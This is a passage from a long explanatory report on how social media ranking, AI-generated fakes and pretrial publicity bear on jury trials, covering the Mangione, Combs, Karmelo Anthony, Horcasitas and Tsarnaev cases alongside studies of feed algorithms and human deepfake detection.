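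By then the defence had asked Garnett to dismiss the federal indictment or at least rule out the death penalty, claiming that officials had "fatally prejudiced" the case in six ways. Death Penalty Focus' *Luigi Mangione's lawyers file motion to dismiss federal death penalty charges* lists Bondi's press release, her Instagram post, her Fox News appearance and a staged "perp walk", in which armed officers led Mangione up a Manhattan pier, among these. The lawyers argued that Bondi's remarks had tainted the grand jury. In a 121-page answer, prosecutors wrote that pretrial publicity, "even when intense, is not itself a constitutional defect", and that careful questioning of potential jurors was the right remedy.

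In January 2026 Garnett removed the death penalty on a different ground, so her ruling did not settle whether the officials' posts had damaged the jury pool. The capital charge required a killing in the course of a "crime of violence", and she held that the federal stalking offence did not qualify, as JURIST's *New York judge drops death penalty for Luigi Mangione* (2026) explains. Prosecutors did not appeal.

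### Where the cases stand in December 2026

No jury has heard evidence against Mangione. Federal jury selection was due to start on January 5, 2027, after a state trial in September 2026. On August 14, 2026, Mangione pleaded guilty to the two remaining federal counts, both for stalking that resulted in death, so no federal jury is needed. "I shot Mr. Thompson in Manhattan, and he died," he told the court. Garnett will sentence him on December 18. He faces up to life in prison, though the advisory guideline range is roughly 24 to 30 years (Miller, 2026, *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month*).

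The state case is still open. Axios' *Luigi Mangione admits killing UnitedHealthcare CEO* (2026) reported that his lawyers immediately asked the state court to dismiss the murder charge and all but one of the others. They rely on double jeopardy, the rule against prosecuting someone twice for the same offence, which is broader in New York law than in the US Constitution. The state judge, Gregory Carro, postponed the trial and will take up the question on December 10. Robert Mintz, a former federal prosecutor whom Miller interviewed, expects Carro to drop some counts and let the murder charge go ahead.

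If it does, the guilty plea will itself be pretrial publicity. The majority in *Skilling* relied partly on the fact that the Houston coverage included no confession, but potential jurors in Manhattan have now had months to see one. Mangione's plea differs from the filmed confession in *Rideau* because he made it in open court with his lawyers beside him, and prosecutors may be able to introduce it as evidence anyway.

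### How engagement ranking works

A post can reach 3 million people because many users search for it or pass it to friends, or because the platform puts it at the top of their feeds. Most large platforms use engagement ranking in at least one of their feeds, which orders posts by how likely each user is to click, watch, reply or share. The details differ between platforms and change often, but the basic procedure has four steps.

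1. The platform collects signals about the user. On TikTok these include every second of watch time, every replay and every pause, so a user need not press any button to influence the feed. Other signals are likes, shares, replies and the accounts someone follows.
2. For each post that it could show, including posts from accounts the user does not follow, a machine-learning model uses the signals to predict how likely this user is to react in each possible way.
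3. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, which is the value the company puts on that reaction, and adds up the results to give the post a score.
4. The feed shows the posts in order of score, and whatever the user does next becomes a new signal.

Take an invented defendant named Smith, who is awaiting trial for murder, and three invented posts about him. An hour ago a newspaper posted a report of a pretrial hearing. Two hours ago a commentator posted an accusation, calling Smith a monster who must never walk free. Yesterday a fan posted a tribute, a montage of Smith's photographs set to music. Suppose the platform gives a like 1 point, a share 5 and a reply 10, and its model makes these predictions for a user called Ana, who often watches fan videos:

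| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a share | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court report | 4% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.14 |
| Accusation | 5% | 2% | 4% | 0.55 |
| Tribute | 12% | 5% | 3% | 0.67 |

The tribute's score is 0.12 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.67. A chronological feed, which puts the newest post first, would show Ana the court report, then the accusation, then the tribute. The ranked feed reverses that order, although Ana is very unlikely to react to any of the three.

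Amplification is the extra reach that a post gets from its place in the ranking. If 1,000 users like Ana all see the first post, but only 500 scroll to the second and 200 to the third, the tribute reaches 200 people in the chronological feed and 1,000 in the ranked one. Its amplification is therefore 800 people, while the court report reaches 800 fewer.

The calculation does not include accuracy or approval. If an admirer of Smith replies to call the accusation a lie, the platform still has one more reply to learn from. The weights are a business decision, and an owner can also raise the scores of particular accounts. Changing the weights can change which post comes first. If the platform gave 10 points for opening a news article and Ana had a 6% chance of opening the court report, the report would score 0.74 and come first.

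The order also differs between users. Ben, who lives on Ana's street and likes to argue about crime, might get a score of 0.80 for the accusation and 0.27 for the tribute. A court could once find out what potential jurors had seen by collecting the local newspapers, as the justices did in *Irvin*. Ana and Ben could arrive at the same jury selection after months of opposite coverage, without necessarily knowing that their feeds differed.

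### What ranking does to real feeds

The invented probabilities are based on the assumption that emotional posts get more reactions. *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election* (Biswas, Sabet and Lin, 2025) found this pattern in 51,680 political videos, where toxic and partisan material consistently drew more engagement. This finding describes how users behave, and a platform could still rank such videos low.

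To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers need to know what the same people would have seen without it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared each participant's ranked Twitter feed with the chronological feed they would otherwise have had. The researchers registered their analysis plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results. The ranked feed contained more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to the other political side, and participants reported that these made them feel worse about that side. Participants did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected. Ordering posts by what users said they wanted made the feed less angry and partisan, but it may also have shown users more views they already held.

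This is good evidence that ranking raises the share of hostile material in a feed. The hostility was towards political opponents rather than defendants, so applying the finding to criminal cases is an inference, though a reasonable one.

In an earlier and much larger experiment, Huszár and colleagues, working with Twitter's own staff, assigned about 2 million users to a chronological feed. According to the summary in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), ranking increased the reach of right-leaning politicians and news sources more than that of left-leaning ones, but there was no evidence that it amplified extreme groups.

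It is harder to show whether any of this changes opinions. The best evidence of such an effect is *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active X users in the United States to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Some participants had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching ranking on and off separately.

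People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more, and their views shifted to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to give priority to issues important to Republicans, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The last result is the most relevant to jury trials because it concerns attitudes to real criminal proceedings. However, it does not measure belief in anyone's guilt, and no participants heard evidence afterwards.

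Moving from the ranked to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to people on the ranked feed having started to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking stopped. If posts about a trial work in the same way, telling jurors on the first day to leave the app would do little to change the opinions they had already formed or the accounts they already followed.

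Other results point to small effects or none. Neither switch in the X experiment changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other one. Costa's *Does X's algorithm push politics right* contrasts this experiment with a study conducted with Meta during the 2020 US election, in which turning off Facebook's ranking had no measurable effect on political attitudes. The two experiments gave consistent results for switching ranking off, so the Meta result leaves open how ranking affected users when they first encountered it, which is the question that matters for a juror who has been scrolling for years.

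Opinions about a new defendant may shift more easily than party loyalty. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that views on current issues are more malleable than political identity. Few people had any opinion of Mangione before December 9, 2024. But jurors also hear a trial after seeing the publicity, and in Locatelli's pooled experiments a trial cut the effect of publicity by about half.

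*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimated how a chronological feed affects a whole debate rather than individual opinions. The chronological feed consistently made the debate less segregated, an effect that does not appear when researchers study users one at a time. It also increased engagement in about a third of the months studied.

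Platforms can also change how they rank posts without going back to chronological order. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month comparison, covering roughly 20 million posts, of a feed ranked by engagement, a chronological feed and a feed that pushed down toxic posts and the most prolific posters. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings on real users' feeds against an unchanged control, with ten outcomes fixed in advance, and found that ranking could reduce polarisation without reducing engagement. Neither experiment concerned posts about trials.

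### From the feed to the jury box

These experiments show that ranking changes which posts people see, and one shows that it can change some opinions. Nobody has shown that ranking produced Mangione's popularity. Finkelstein and colleagues and ISD counted posts and views but had no chronological feed for comparison. ISD's 30 trending posts had by definition already spread. Stewart and Laperle note that some researchers blamed bots, or automated accounts, for the first surge, though they think the campaign's persistence suggests real support as well.

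None of the studies of the Mangione case discussed here recorded the feeds of potential jurors, and neither did the experiments on ranking. Blanche Boomla, a student researcher at the London School of Economics, used TikTok's data service for researchers to collect public videos about the case from the day of the killing to the end of January 2025, with their views, likes, comments and shares. These data cannot show how many of the viewers live in Manhattan and could be called for jury service there. The shadow jury study included everyday exposure to publicity, but did not examine how a platform had chosen what people saw.

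The prosecutors correctly objected that the defence could name no juror who had seen the reposts, but the same objection would defeat almost any complaint about a feed, because outsiders cannot see a feed and its user is unlikely to remember most of it. The platforms hold the records. A useful study would ask people called for jury service to share their feed history, compare it with a chronological version, and then have them watch a trial and vote on a verdict.

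### Why favourable publicity worries prosecutors

Publicity in Mangione's favour could make jurors doubt the evidence. Finkelstein and colleagues found many posts alleging that police had planted the gun, the false identification and the foreign currency found on him. Such publicity could also lead to jury nullification. *The Sixth Amendment's Catch-22* defines this as jurors accepting that the prosecution has proved its case but declining to convict because they disagree with the law, sympathise with the defendant or approve of what he did.

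Nullification is difficult to prevent because jurors do not have to give reasons for a verdict, and prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal. The prosecution also has fewer remedies against publicity than the defendant, because the Sixth Amendment right to an impartial jury and the claim of presumed prejudice belong to the accused. Prosecutors can question potential jurors and remove some of them, but screening people by their social media use would, according to the essay, mainly remove the young.

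A criminal verdict in New York must be unanimous, so one determined juror cannot acquit but can prevent a verdict and force prosecutors to start again. If 5% of potential jurors would refuse to convict whatever the evidence, and questioning detected none of them, the chance that a randomly picked jury of twelve would include at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If 1% would refuse, the chance is 11%. In practice lone dissenters often give way, and Kalven and Zeisel's finding that the first majority nearly always prevails suggests that a full acquittal would need many sympathetic jurors.

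It is not known how many people would go that far. Online discussion of nullification was common enough for Finkelstein and colleagues to remark on it, and supporters have given more than $1.5 million to Mangione's defence fund, according to WNYC's *Mangione pleads guilty in federal court, leaving fate of state trial uncertain* (2026). But calling a killing "somewhat justified" in a survey is very different from refusing to convict as a sworn juror. Even among the heaviest social media users in the survey, 59% thought the gunman was more at fault than Thompson.

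Officials' attacks on Mangione may have added to the sympathy for him. Sarena Townsend, a former Brooklyn prosecutor, told Courthouse News that the statements by Trump, Bondi and others had "really backfired" with New Yorkers and could make potential jurors distrust the police and prosecutors. If she is right, the same clip of the president could prejudice some jurors against Mangione and others against the prosecution.

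Research on publicity that favours the defendant applies only partly to Mangione's case. In Ruva and Coy's experiment, the favourable articles offered another explanation for the child's death. Mangione has now admitted the shooting in federal court, which leaves little room for another explanation. If Judge Carro lets the murder charge go to trial, prosecutors will have more reason to fear jurors who do not object to the killing than jurors who doubt that he did it.

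## The Combs, Anthony and Horcasitas cases: AI-generated video and images

Most of the popular posts about Mangione took a side on a real killing. Generative AI also lets people fabricate events, such as testimony from a witness who was never in court. Strangers did this with the 2025 trial of the musician Sean Combs. A year later, fake pictures of a Texas teenager spread online while a jury was trying him for murder. In Arizona, a family openly used AI to depict a dead relative addressing the judge who was about to sentence his killer.

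### Invented witnesses at the Combs trial

Federal prosecutors in New York accused Combs, a rapper and producer also known as Diddy, of leading a criminal organisation that coerced women into sex with escorts. The trial lasted about seven weeks and ended in early July 2025. Federal courts do not allow photographs or video of criminal trials, so only people who attended in person could watch the testimony.

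Influencers and livestreamers gathered outside the courthouse and "filled a void created by the ban on cameras in courtrooms", according to a person quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Combs, Mangione Cases Drag Staid Federal Court Into TikTok Era* (2025). Other people filled it with fabricated videos. NewsNation's *Oprah, Alicia Keys and others targeted in Diddy trial deepfake videos* describes clips on YouTube and TikTok that presented Oprah Winfrey, Jennifer Lawrence and Jim Carrey as witnesses, although none of them had any part in the case. In one invented scene, somebody opened a "mysterious envelope" in court while the singer Alicia Keys was testifying. In another video, the actor Eddie Murphy supposedly told jurors that Combs had abused him.

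Indicator, a US publication that investigates digital deception, counted 26 YouTube channels that mixed false claims about Combs with AI-generated material. Over twelve months they posted roughly 900 videos about him and drew nearly 70 million views, or about 78,000 per video. One channel, Pak Gov Update, began with clips about public pensions in Pakistan, the most popular of which got 18,000 views. It then switched to Combs, and a half-hour video with an AI-generated narrator, clips from television news and a picture of a weeping Jay-Z got 113,000 views. The picture carried the words "I WILL BE DEAD SOON", which Jay-Z never said.

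The history of that channel suggests a commercial motive. Ally Madrone of DeepMedia AI, a media analysis company, told NewsNation that somebody was more likely trying to shift opinion, since platforms pay little to channels without millions of followers. But a small payment may be worth having if the videos cost almost nothing to make, and it is hard to see what a channel about Pakistani pensions would gain from changing minds about Combs.

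The Star's *AI videos push Combs trial misinformation, researchers say* (2025) reported Indicator's figures while jurors were deliberating. The count includes repeat views and viewers anywhere in the world, so it does not measure how many people in the New York jury pool watched. It also leaves out anyone who saw only the thumbnail, the still picture that advertises a video in a feed. The makers put their invented quotations on the thumbnails, so a person could read the claim without playing the video.

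Jurors would recognise some of these fakes at once. Sara Jodka, a lawyer who specialises in AI and privacy, told NewsNation that jurors know who took the stand. She was more worried about fakes depicting events outside the courtroom, such as a false interview in which a celebrity describes an attack by Combs before the trial. Jurors cannot check that against what they saw in court. The judge had not sequestered the Combs jurors, so they went home every night.

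On July 2, 2025, the jury acquitted Combs of racketeering and sex trafficking, the most serious charges, and convicted him of two counts of transporting people for prostitution. As in Skilling, the split verdict is some evidence that the jurors weighed the charges separately. The reports on the videos don't identify any juror who had seen one, and nobody appears to have asked the jurors after the trial.

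Removal by the platforms was a weak safeguard here. YouTube took down the videos NewsNation had flagged, for breaking its spam rules. TikTok did the same, and said it had already removed one of them. But NewsNation had found the videos first, and by the time Indicator published its list, the channels on it had been collecting views for up to a year.

### The Anthony trial and the ban on cameras

On April 2, 2025, Karmelo Anthony stabbed Austin Metcalf to death at a school athletics meeting in Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. Both were 17. Anthony, who had been sitting under the tent of Metcalf's team, said he had acted in self-defence. He is Black and Metcalf was white, and a large number of social media posts turned the killing into a racial dispute, as Stengle (2026) recounts in *Texas judge denies Karmelo Anthony's request for new trial in deadly stabbing*. Jury selection began on June 1, 2026.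 The jury found Anthony guilty of murder and, on June 9, sentenced him to 35 years in prison.

Judge John Roach had tried to shield the trial from all this. Ten months before the trial, he issued a gag order that neither side had requested. He later banned cameras, audio recording and livestreaming from the courtroom and closed parts of the courthouse grounds to demonstrators. According to the defence's account in Court TV's *Karmelo Anthony cites secret agreements, closed doors in bid for new trial* (2026), he admitted nine journalists a day and a few dozen members of the public.

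Roach wrote in his order that unrestricted access could compromise "courtroom security, juror privacy, and the Defendant's right to fair trial", according to the Garland Journal. After the verdict, he told the Dallas television station WFAA that banning cameras had been "an easy decision", according to WRGA's *Judge defends barring cameras from Karmelo Anthony murder trial* (2026). He wanted to keep commentary and public pressure from influencing the proceedings or the jury.

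Roach also had reason to worry about safety. PBS's *Karmelo Anthony's lawyer asks for new trial over track meet killing* reports that a prosecutor later described threats against Roach, false autopsy reports on the internet and attempts to intimidate witnesses. Many of the witnesses were teenagers, and an opinion piece in The Daily Signal (2026) defended the ban by arguing that young people should be able to testify without becoming targets for harassment.

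The camera ban did not prevent fakes. On the day Anthony was sentenced, an X user posted a picture of him crying in court with the caption "I wish I could hug him". Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, showed that the picture was fake, because cameras were banned from the courtroom and the hairstyle did not match the close-cropped hair in a court sketch and in Anthony's new police photograph. A CBS News team that verifies online material found numerous AI-generated images of the case, most of them unlabeled. In CBS News' *AI‑generated images fuel confusion during Karmelo Anthony trial*, the producer Layla Ferris said that commenters did not seem to notice the images were AI-generated. She thought that people were caught up in the emotion of the pictures.

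Several lawyers argued that real footage would have helped. In *Judge in the Karmelo Anthony Murder Trial Reveals Truth* (2026), a write-up of a discussion on Megyn Kelly's talk show, the self-defence specialist Andrew Branca said he could answer false claims about the George Zimmerman and Kyle Rittenhouse trials because he had watched every minute of them. Both men had also claimed self-defence after killings that divided the country. For Anthony's trial, Branca had to rely on journalists, who are mostly not lawyers and may miss what matters. Another guest, the defence lawyer Mark Eiglarsh, thought that even a sound recording would have helped considerably.

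Roach partly agreed. He said some of the reports had made him wonder whether their writers had been in the same courtroom, and he sometimes thought he should have provided an audio stream. But he expected people to distort whatever they heard, "and so what's the point?"

Neither side has much evidence. Nobody has compared the spread of fakes about televised trials with the spread of fakes about closed ones, and Branca himself said that lies about the televised Zimmerman and Rittenhouse trials were inevitable. The camera ban also helped fact-checkers. Thompson and Ferris both used it as a quick test, since any supposed photograph of the trial had to be fake. If hours of real video were circulating, someone could alter a few seconds, and viewers would have no such test. Law360's *Judiciary Cites AI Deepfakes In Opposing Courtroom Cameras* reports that the federal courts' policymaking body used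 a related argument against two bills that would bring cameras into federal courtrooms.

Footage would also help the public more than the jury. Anthony's jurors heard the testimony themselves and did not need a recording to know that a quotation was invented. Full video could protect confidence in the verdict and limit false beliefs among people who might serve at a retrial, but it could also expose witnesses who have yet to testify to the testimony of others. Releasing the recording after the verdict would avoid this problem, but there would be no real footage to counter the fakes during the trial.

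The Constitution largely leaves it to judges and legislatures to decide whether to allow cameras in court. In 1965 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Billie Sol Estes, a Texas financier, because broadcasters had disrupted his case. In 1981 it ruled that states may allow cameras as long as the defendant still gets a fair trial. Neither decision gives anyone a right to televise proceedings. Defendants do have a right to a public trial, and Anthony's new lawyers relied on that right when they asked for a retrial in July 2026.

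Anthony's lawyers focused on an overflow room, where people who could not get a seat had followed jury selection. Roach did not provide one once the trial began. The lawyers argued that this partly closed the courtroom, so the test from the 1984 Supreme Court case *Waller v. Georgia* applied. Under *Waller*, a judge who closes a hearing must have an overriding reason, close no more than that reason requires, consider alternatives and record findings that support the decision. The lawyers said Roach had held no hearing on the restrictions. They also cited his television interview, in which, according to FOX 4's *Karmelo Anthony new trial hearing*, he said he could have sent sound to an overflow room but did not want bloggers and influencers to twist it.

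Prosecutors answered that members of the public had filled the two dozen seats, including reporters who passed on what they heard, and that Anthony's first lawyers had given up the point by not objecting. The second argument could be decisive on appeal, because a defendant who objects in time to an unlawful closure does not have to show that it changed the verdict. A defendant who does not object in time usually loses that advantage.

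The retrial motion also revealed that the two sides had privately agreed before the trial to leave out damaging evidence about the characters of both teenagers. The prosecutor Bill Wirskye testified that one purpose was to keep such material off the public record, where it might taint the jury pool. The lawyers did not write the agreement down, and gave Roach only a vague motion that never appeared on the public docket. On the last day of evidence, they disagreed about whether the deal still held if Anthony testified. Roach said he could not enforce an agreement made off the record. According to his new lawyers, Anthony had ten minutes to decide, and he did not testify. His former lawyer Toby Shook said that Anthony's testimony would have been the "only effective way" for jurors to hear why he had used deadly force.

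Roach did not rule on any of this. Anthony's lawyers objected that Roach had publicly endorsed both the verdict and his own restrictions, and KERA News' *Motion for new judge in Karmelo Anthony murder trial appeal approved* (2026) reports that a retired judge, Michael Chitty, took over. For the hearings on the motion, the 296th Judicial District Court's *Order Providing Public Access to the Evidentiary Hearing and the Post-Trial Proceedings* (2026) allowed what Roach had refused. It provided for an overflow room and a live audio and video feed, and described both as "available and reasonable". The prosecution did not object. By then there was no jury to protect, so the order does not prove that a feed would have been safe in June.

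On August 22 Chitty denied the motion in half a page. He said he had reviewed the evidence and arguments but did not explain his reasoning, so his ruling gives other judges no guidance on how far they may restrict access to a trial to keep people from using it to make fakes. Anthony's lawyers said they would appeal.

### The dead victim's video in *State v. Horcasitas*

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey in November 2021 after a confrontation at a red light in Arizona. Pelkey had got out of his truck and was walking towards Horcasitas's car. A first jury found Horcasitas guilty, but he won a new trial because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury rejected his claim of self-defence and convicted him of manslaughter.

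At the sentencing hearing in 2025, the judge heard from Pelkey's family and friends. A lawyer for the family told The Copper Courier that Arizona lets victims and their relatives make such statements in any digital format. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had not known what to say, so she wrote a script from her brother's point of view and used AI to make a video of his likeness delivering it. The likeness said it was a "version" of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It told Horcasitas that in another life the two could have been friends, and it spoke of forgiveness. The video also contained real footage of Pelkey.

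Judge Todd Lang said "I loved that AI," called the forgiveness "genuine" and said that it reflected the character the other speakers had described. He then imposed 10.5 years. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) explains that 10.5 years was both the standard term and the maximum available, because prosecutors had not alleged any aggravating factors.

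On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but set aside his sentence, so he gets a new sentencing hearing rather than a new trial. Wales made the video after the guilty verdict and no juror saw it, so it could have affected only the length of the sentence.

Horcasitas had not objected when the family played the video, so on appeal he had to meet a stricter standard, known in Arizona as fundamental error. He had to show that the judge had made a mistake serious enough to make the hearing unfair.

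The three appeal judges found that it was. They compared the video with photographs in *State v. Rose*, a 2013 Arizona Supreme Court decision about the murder of a police officer. Those photographs, which showed the officer's children at his grave, had come close to the limit of what a sentencing judge should see, but they recorded a real event. The judges wrote that the AI video "does not reflect actual events". It showed thoughts that the victim's sister had imagined for him. The judges did not object to the real footage that Wales had included.

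The state had a reasonable reply. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), its lawyers and the family argued that the video was clearly credited to the sister and was no different from other videos families show at such hearings. They also argued that she had known her brother well, and that the script was consistent with something he had written, which another relative read out in court.

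The appeal judges thought the disclosure did not address the problem. Telling a judge how a video was made does not change whose words it presents. If Wales had read the script aloud, everyone would have understood it as her belief about her brother and could have given it the weight a grieving sister's belief deserves. In the video, Pelkey himself appeared to hold those views. The judges wrote that this removed the "interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what the victim thought. The AI figure had also described the video as "a true representation" of him, and the judges wrote of this claim, "No disclaimer could cure that error." Brown (2026), in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, accordingly treats the defect as the attribution of the family's beliefs to Pelkey.

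It is less clear how a message forgiving the defendant harmed him. The appeal judges admitted that the record did not show exactly how the video had affected the sentence, only that it had played a part. Perhaps seeing Pelkey speak so generously made his death seem a greater loss, but the judge might have chosen 10.5 years anyway. In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026), Wales says that Lang spoke for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, though the remarks quoted in the opinion refer to it several times. She also says that she meant to sway the judge. She intends to read the same words herself at the new hearing, which the court has not yet scheduled.

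*Horcasitas* is relevant here because an experienced judge treated the sentiments of an AI-generated figure as the victim's own, even though he knew the figure was AI-generated and had heard it say so. The case is not about publicity or jurors.

### Whether a warning protects the viewer

Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, psychologists who study misinformation, tested the same possibility in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. In three experiments, volunteers watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to a crime or other misconduct. The researchers told some of them beforehand that the video was fake. The confession still influenced these volunteers' judgements of guilt, even when they said they believed the warning.

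Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, and they had found it in written news long before deepfakes existed. One explanation is that people remember a claim more easily than the note that it was false. Another is that a correction leaves a gap in the story. If a fake confession was the only account of who committed a crime, people tend to keep that account until they get a better one. Corrections therefore work better when they supply an alternative.

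The finding means that a fake confession could prejudice jurors even after the judge, the lawyers and every newspaper had exposed it. It also weakens the case for Jodka's proposal, in coverage of the Combs case, to combat misinformation with clear disclaimers on AI-generated content, perhaps just a hashtag. Labels may still be useful, because people who do not know that a confession is fake have no reason to discount it.

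The experiments leave out the days or weeks of evidence that jurors hear next. In Locatelli's pooled results, such evidence weakened the effect of ordinary publicity, and the effect of a fake that everyone knows to be fake might fade even faster. The effect of a deepfake confession would be especially hard to overcome in a case with little other evidence.

Most people who see a fake in a feed will get no warning, as with the unlabelled images in the Anthony case, and will have to spot it themselves. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants in total. On average, people classified material correctly 55.5% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The margin of error ran from 48.9% to 62.1%, so people may have done no better than guessing.

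| Type of material | Average accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |

The margins in all four rows include 50%, and they overlap too much to show that people are better at detecting fake sound than fake pictures. A second way of pooling the results gave a lower detection rate of about 39%.

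Average accuracy rose to 65%, which is above chance, in studies that gave participants training with feedback, a detection program or versions of the fakes with exaggerated flaws. Participants were still wrong about one time in three, and a juror scrolling at home gets none of this help.

A later test by Microsoft researchers produced a similar figure. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca and colleagues (2025) collected about 287,000 judgements from more than 12,500 people who played an online quiz. The players were right 62% of the time. They were looking for fakes, which people reading about a murder usually are not. But a person in a feed can see who posted a picture and can look it up, as Ferris recommends. None of these studies covers the generators of late 2026, so their averages may overstate how well viewers can detect fakes now.

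### Jurors who doubt genuine footage

People who cannot reliably tell real clips from fake ones will also reject real ones. Suppose a person sees 1,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, and correctly classifies 57% of the real clips and 57% of the fakes. This person catches 57 fakes but also rejects 387 of the 900 real clips, so 87% of the 444 rejected clips are real. Most people start by trusting what they see, so they would reject far fewer clips but miss more fakes. Urging them to be more suspicious without making them better at detection leads them to catch more fakes but also reject more real clips.

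Two law professors, Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, named one consequence of deepfakes the "liar's dividend". As the public learns that video can be faked, a guilty person can more easily dismiss a genuine recording. Tesla's lawyers came close to doing this in 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The dead man's family wanted to question Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, about statements he was recorded making about the car's driving software. The lawyers would not vouch for the recordings, arguing that Musk was a frequent target of deepfakes. The judge called the argument "deeply troubling".

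Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested the tactic on more than 15,000 American adults in *The Liar's Dividend*. Participants learned of a scandal involving a politician, who in some versions responded by calling the story misinformation. The false denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. This is reassuring for courts, which rely heavily on video, but the experiments took place before convincing AI video was common.

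Since then, fakes have started to copy the kinds of footage that prosecutors use. Indicator found 24 YouTube channels that mainly or exclusively post AI-generated legal, courtroom or police body-camera material. Together they had drawn more than 1.7 billion views, about 25 times as many as the Combs channels. The total does not show how many viewers were fooled, but someone who has watched a few dozen invented arrests and then learned they were fake may be more skeptical of real body-camera footage.

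In a criminal trial this doubt would mostly help the defence, because the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But the prosecution can call the officer who wore the camera or the technician who copied the file, and jurors who hear them have much better reasons to trust the recording than people who see it in a feed. A juror who already believes that the police fabricate evidence, as many of the posts about Mangione alleged, may not believe those witnesses either.

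### The stalled federal evidence rules

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a recording in a US federal court needs only enough proof for a reasonable juror to conclude that the recording is what the party says it is. The jurors then decide whether it is genuine. The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules has worked on two additions.

Proposed Rule 707 covers output that everyone knows came from a machine. If a party offers such output as the equivalent of an expert's opinion, without an expert to explain it, the output would have to meet the standard for expert testimony. The party would have to show that it rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The committee's example, cited by the law firm Proskauer, is an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

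A draft Rule 901(c) would set a two-step test for suspected deepfakes. A party claiming that an item is an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to support that finding. If it did, the other side could use the item only after persuading the judge that it is more likely than not genuine. The first step would stop lawyers from casting doubt on real footage merely by pointing out that deepfakes exist. The second would take some of the decision away from jurors, which makes sense because people performed poorly in the detection studies.

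Neither proposal is close to becoming law. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish Rule 707 for comment, with the Justice Department opposed. It then heard witnesses at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because judges can already apply the rules on expert testimony to complicated computer analysis. On May 7, 2026, the committee declined to advance either rule, as the law firm Baker Botts reports. It planned a small conference on Rule 707 for the autumn, according to LexVisio (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule could not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing"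 the project.

Having both rules in force would not have changed any of the three cases. Federal evidence rules do not bind an Arizona court, and even in federal court they mostly do not apply at sentencing, where the Pelkey video was shown. The rules apply when a lawyer offers something as evidence, and nobody offered the Combs videos or the picture of Anthony crying to a jury, so a judge had nothing to admit or exclude. If a juror had seen one of them on a phone, the judge would most likely have found out only by asking.

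## The Boston Marathon bombing trial: questioning jurors about what they have seen

On April 15, 2013, the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev set off homemade bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon, killing three people and wounding hundreds. Tamerlan died during the police chase that followed. Dzhokhar stood trial in Boston in 2015 on 30 federal charges, 17 of which could bring a death sentence. The search for him had kept much of the city indoors for a day, so the court could not expect to find jurors who had not heard of the case. It had to question people who already knew a great deal, and ten years later judges were still arguing about whether it had asked them enough.

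### The 100-question form

Over three days in January 2015, Judge George O'Toole had 1,373 prospective jurors come to the federal courthouse and fill in a 100-question form, most of which the prosecution and defence had drafted together. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Tsarnaev* (2022), the form asked about ties to the police, feelings about Islam and Chechens, and any personal connection to the bombing. It also asked where people got their news, how much of it they followed, whether it had led them to form an opinion, and whether they had commented on the case online.

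The forms showed that 68% of the pool already believed Tsarnaev was guilty. According to *The Sixth Amendment's Catch-22*, 85% either believed he was guilty or reported some personal connection to the bombing. O'Toole and the lawyers used the forms to cut the pool to 256 people, whom they questioned one at a time over 21 court days. That left 75 candidates. A few were then excused for hardship, and peremptory strikes reduced the rest to 12 jurors and 6 alternates.

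The 68% mattered less here than in most trials because Tsarnaev did not contest his guilt. The jury's main decision was between death and life in prison. Judge William Kayatta wrote in a later appeal ruling, *United States v. Tsarnaev* (2024), that fewer than half of the people who thought Tsarnaev guilty had also decided that he should die, and that none of the seated jurors had.

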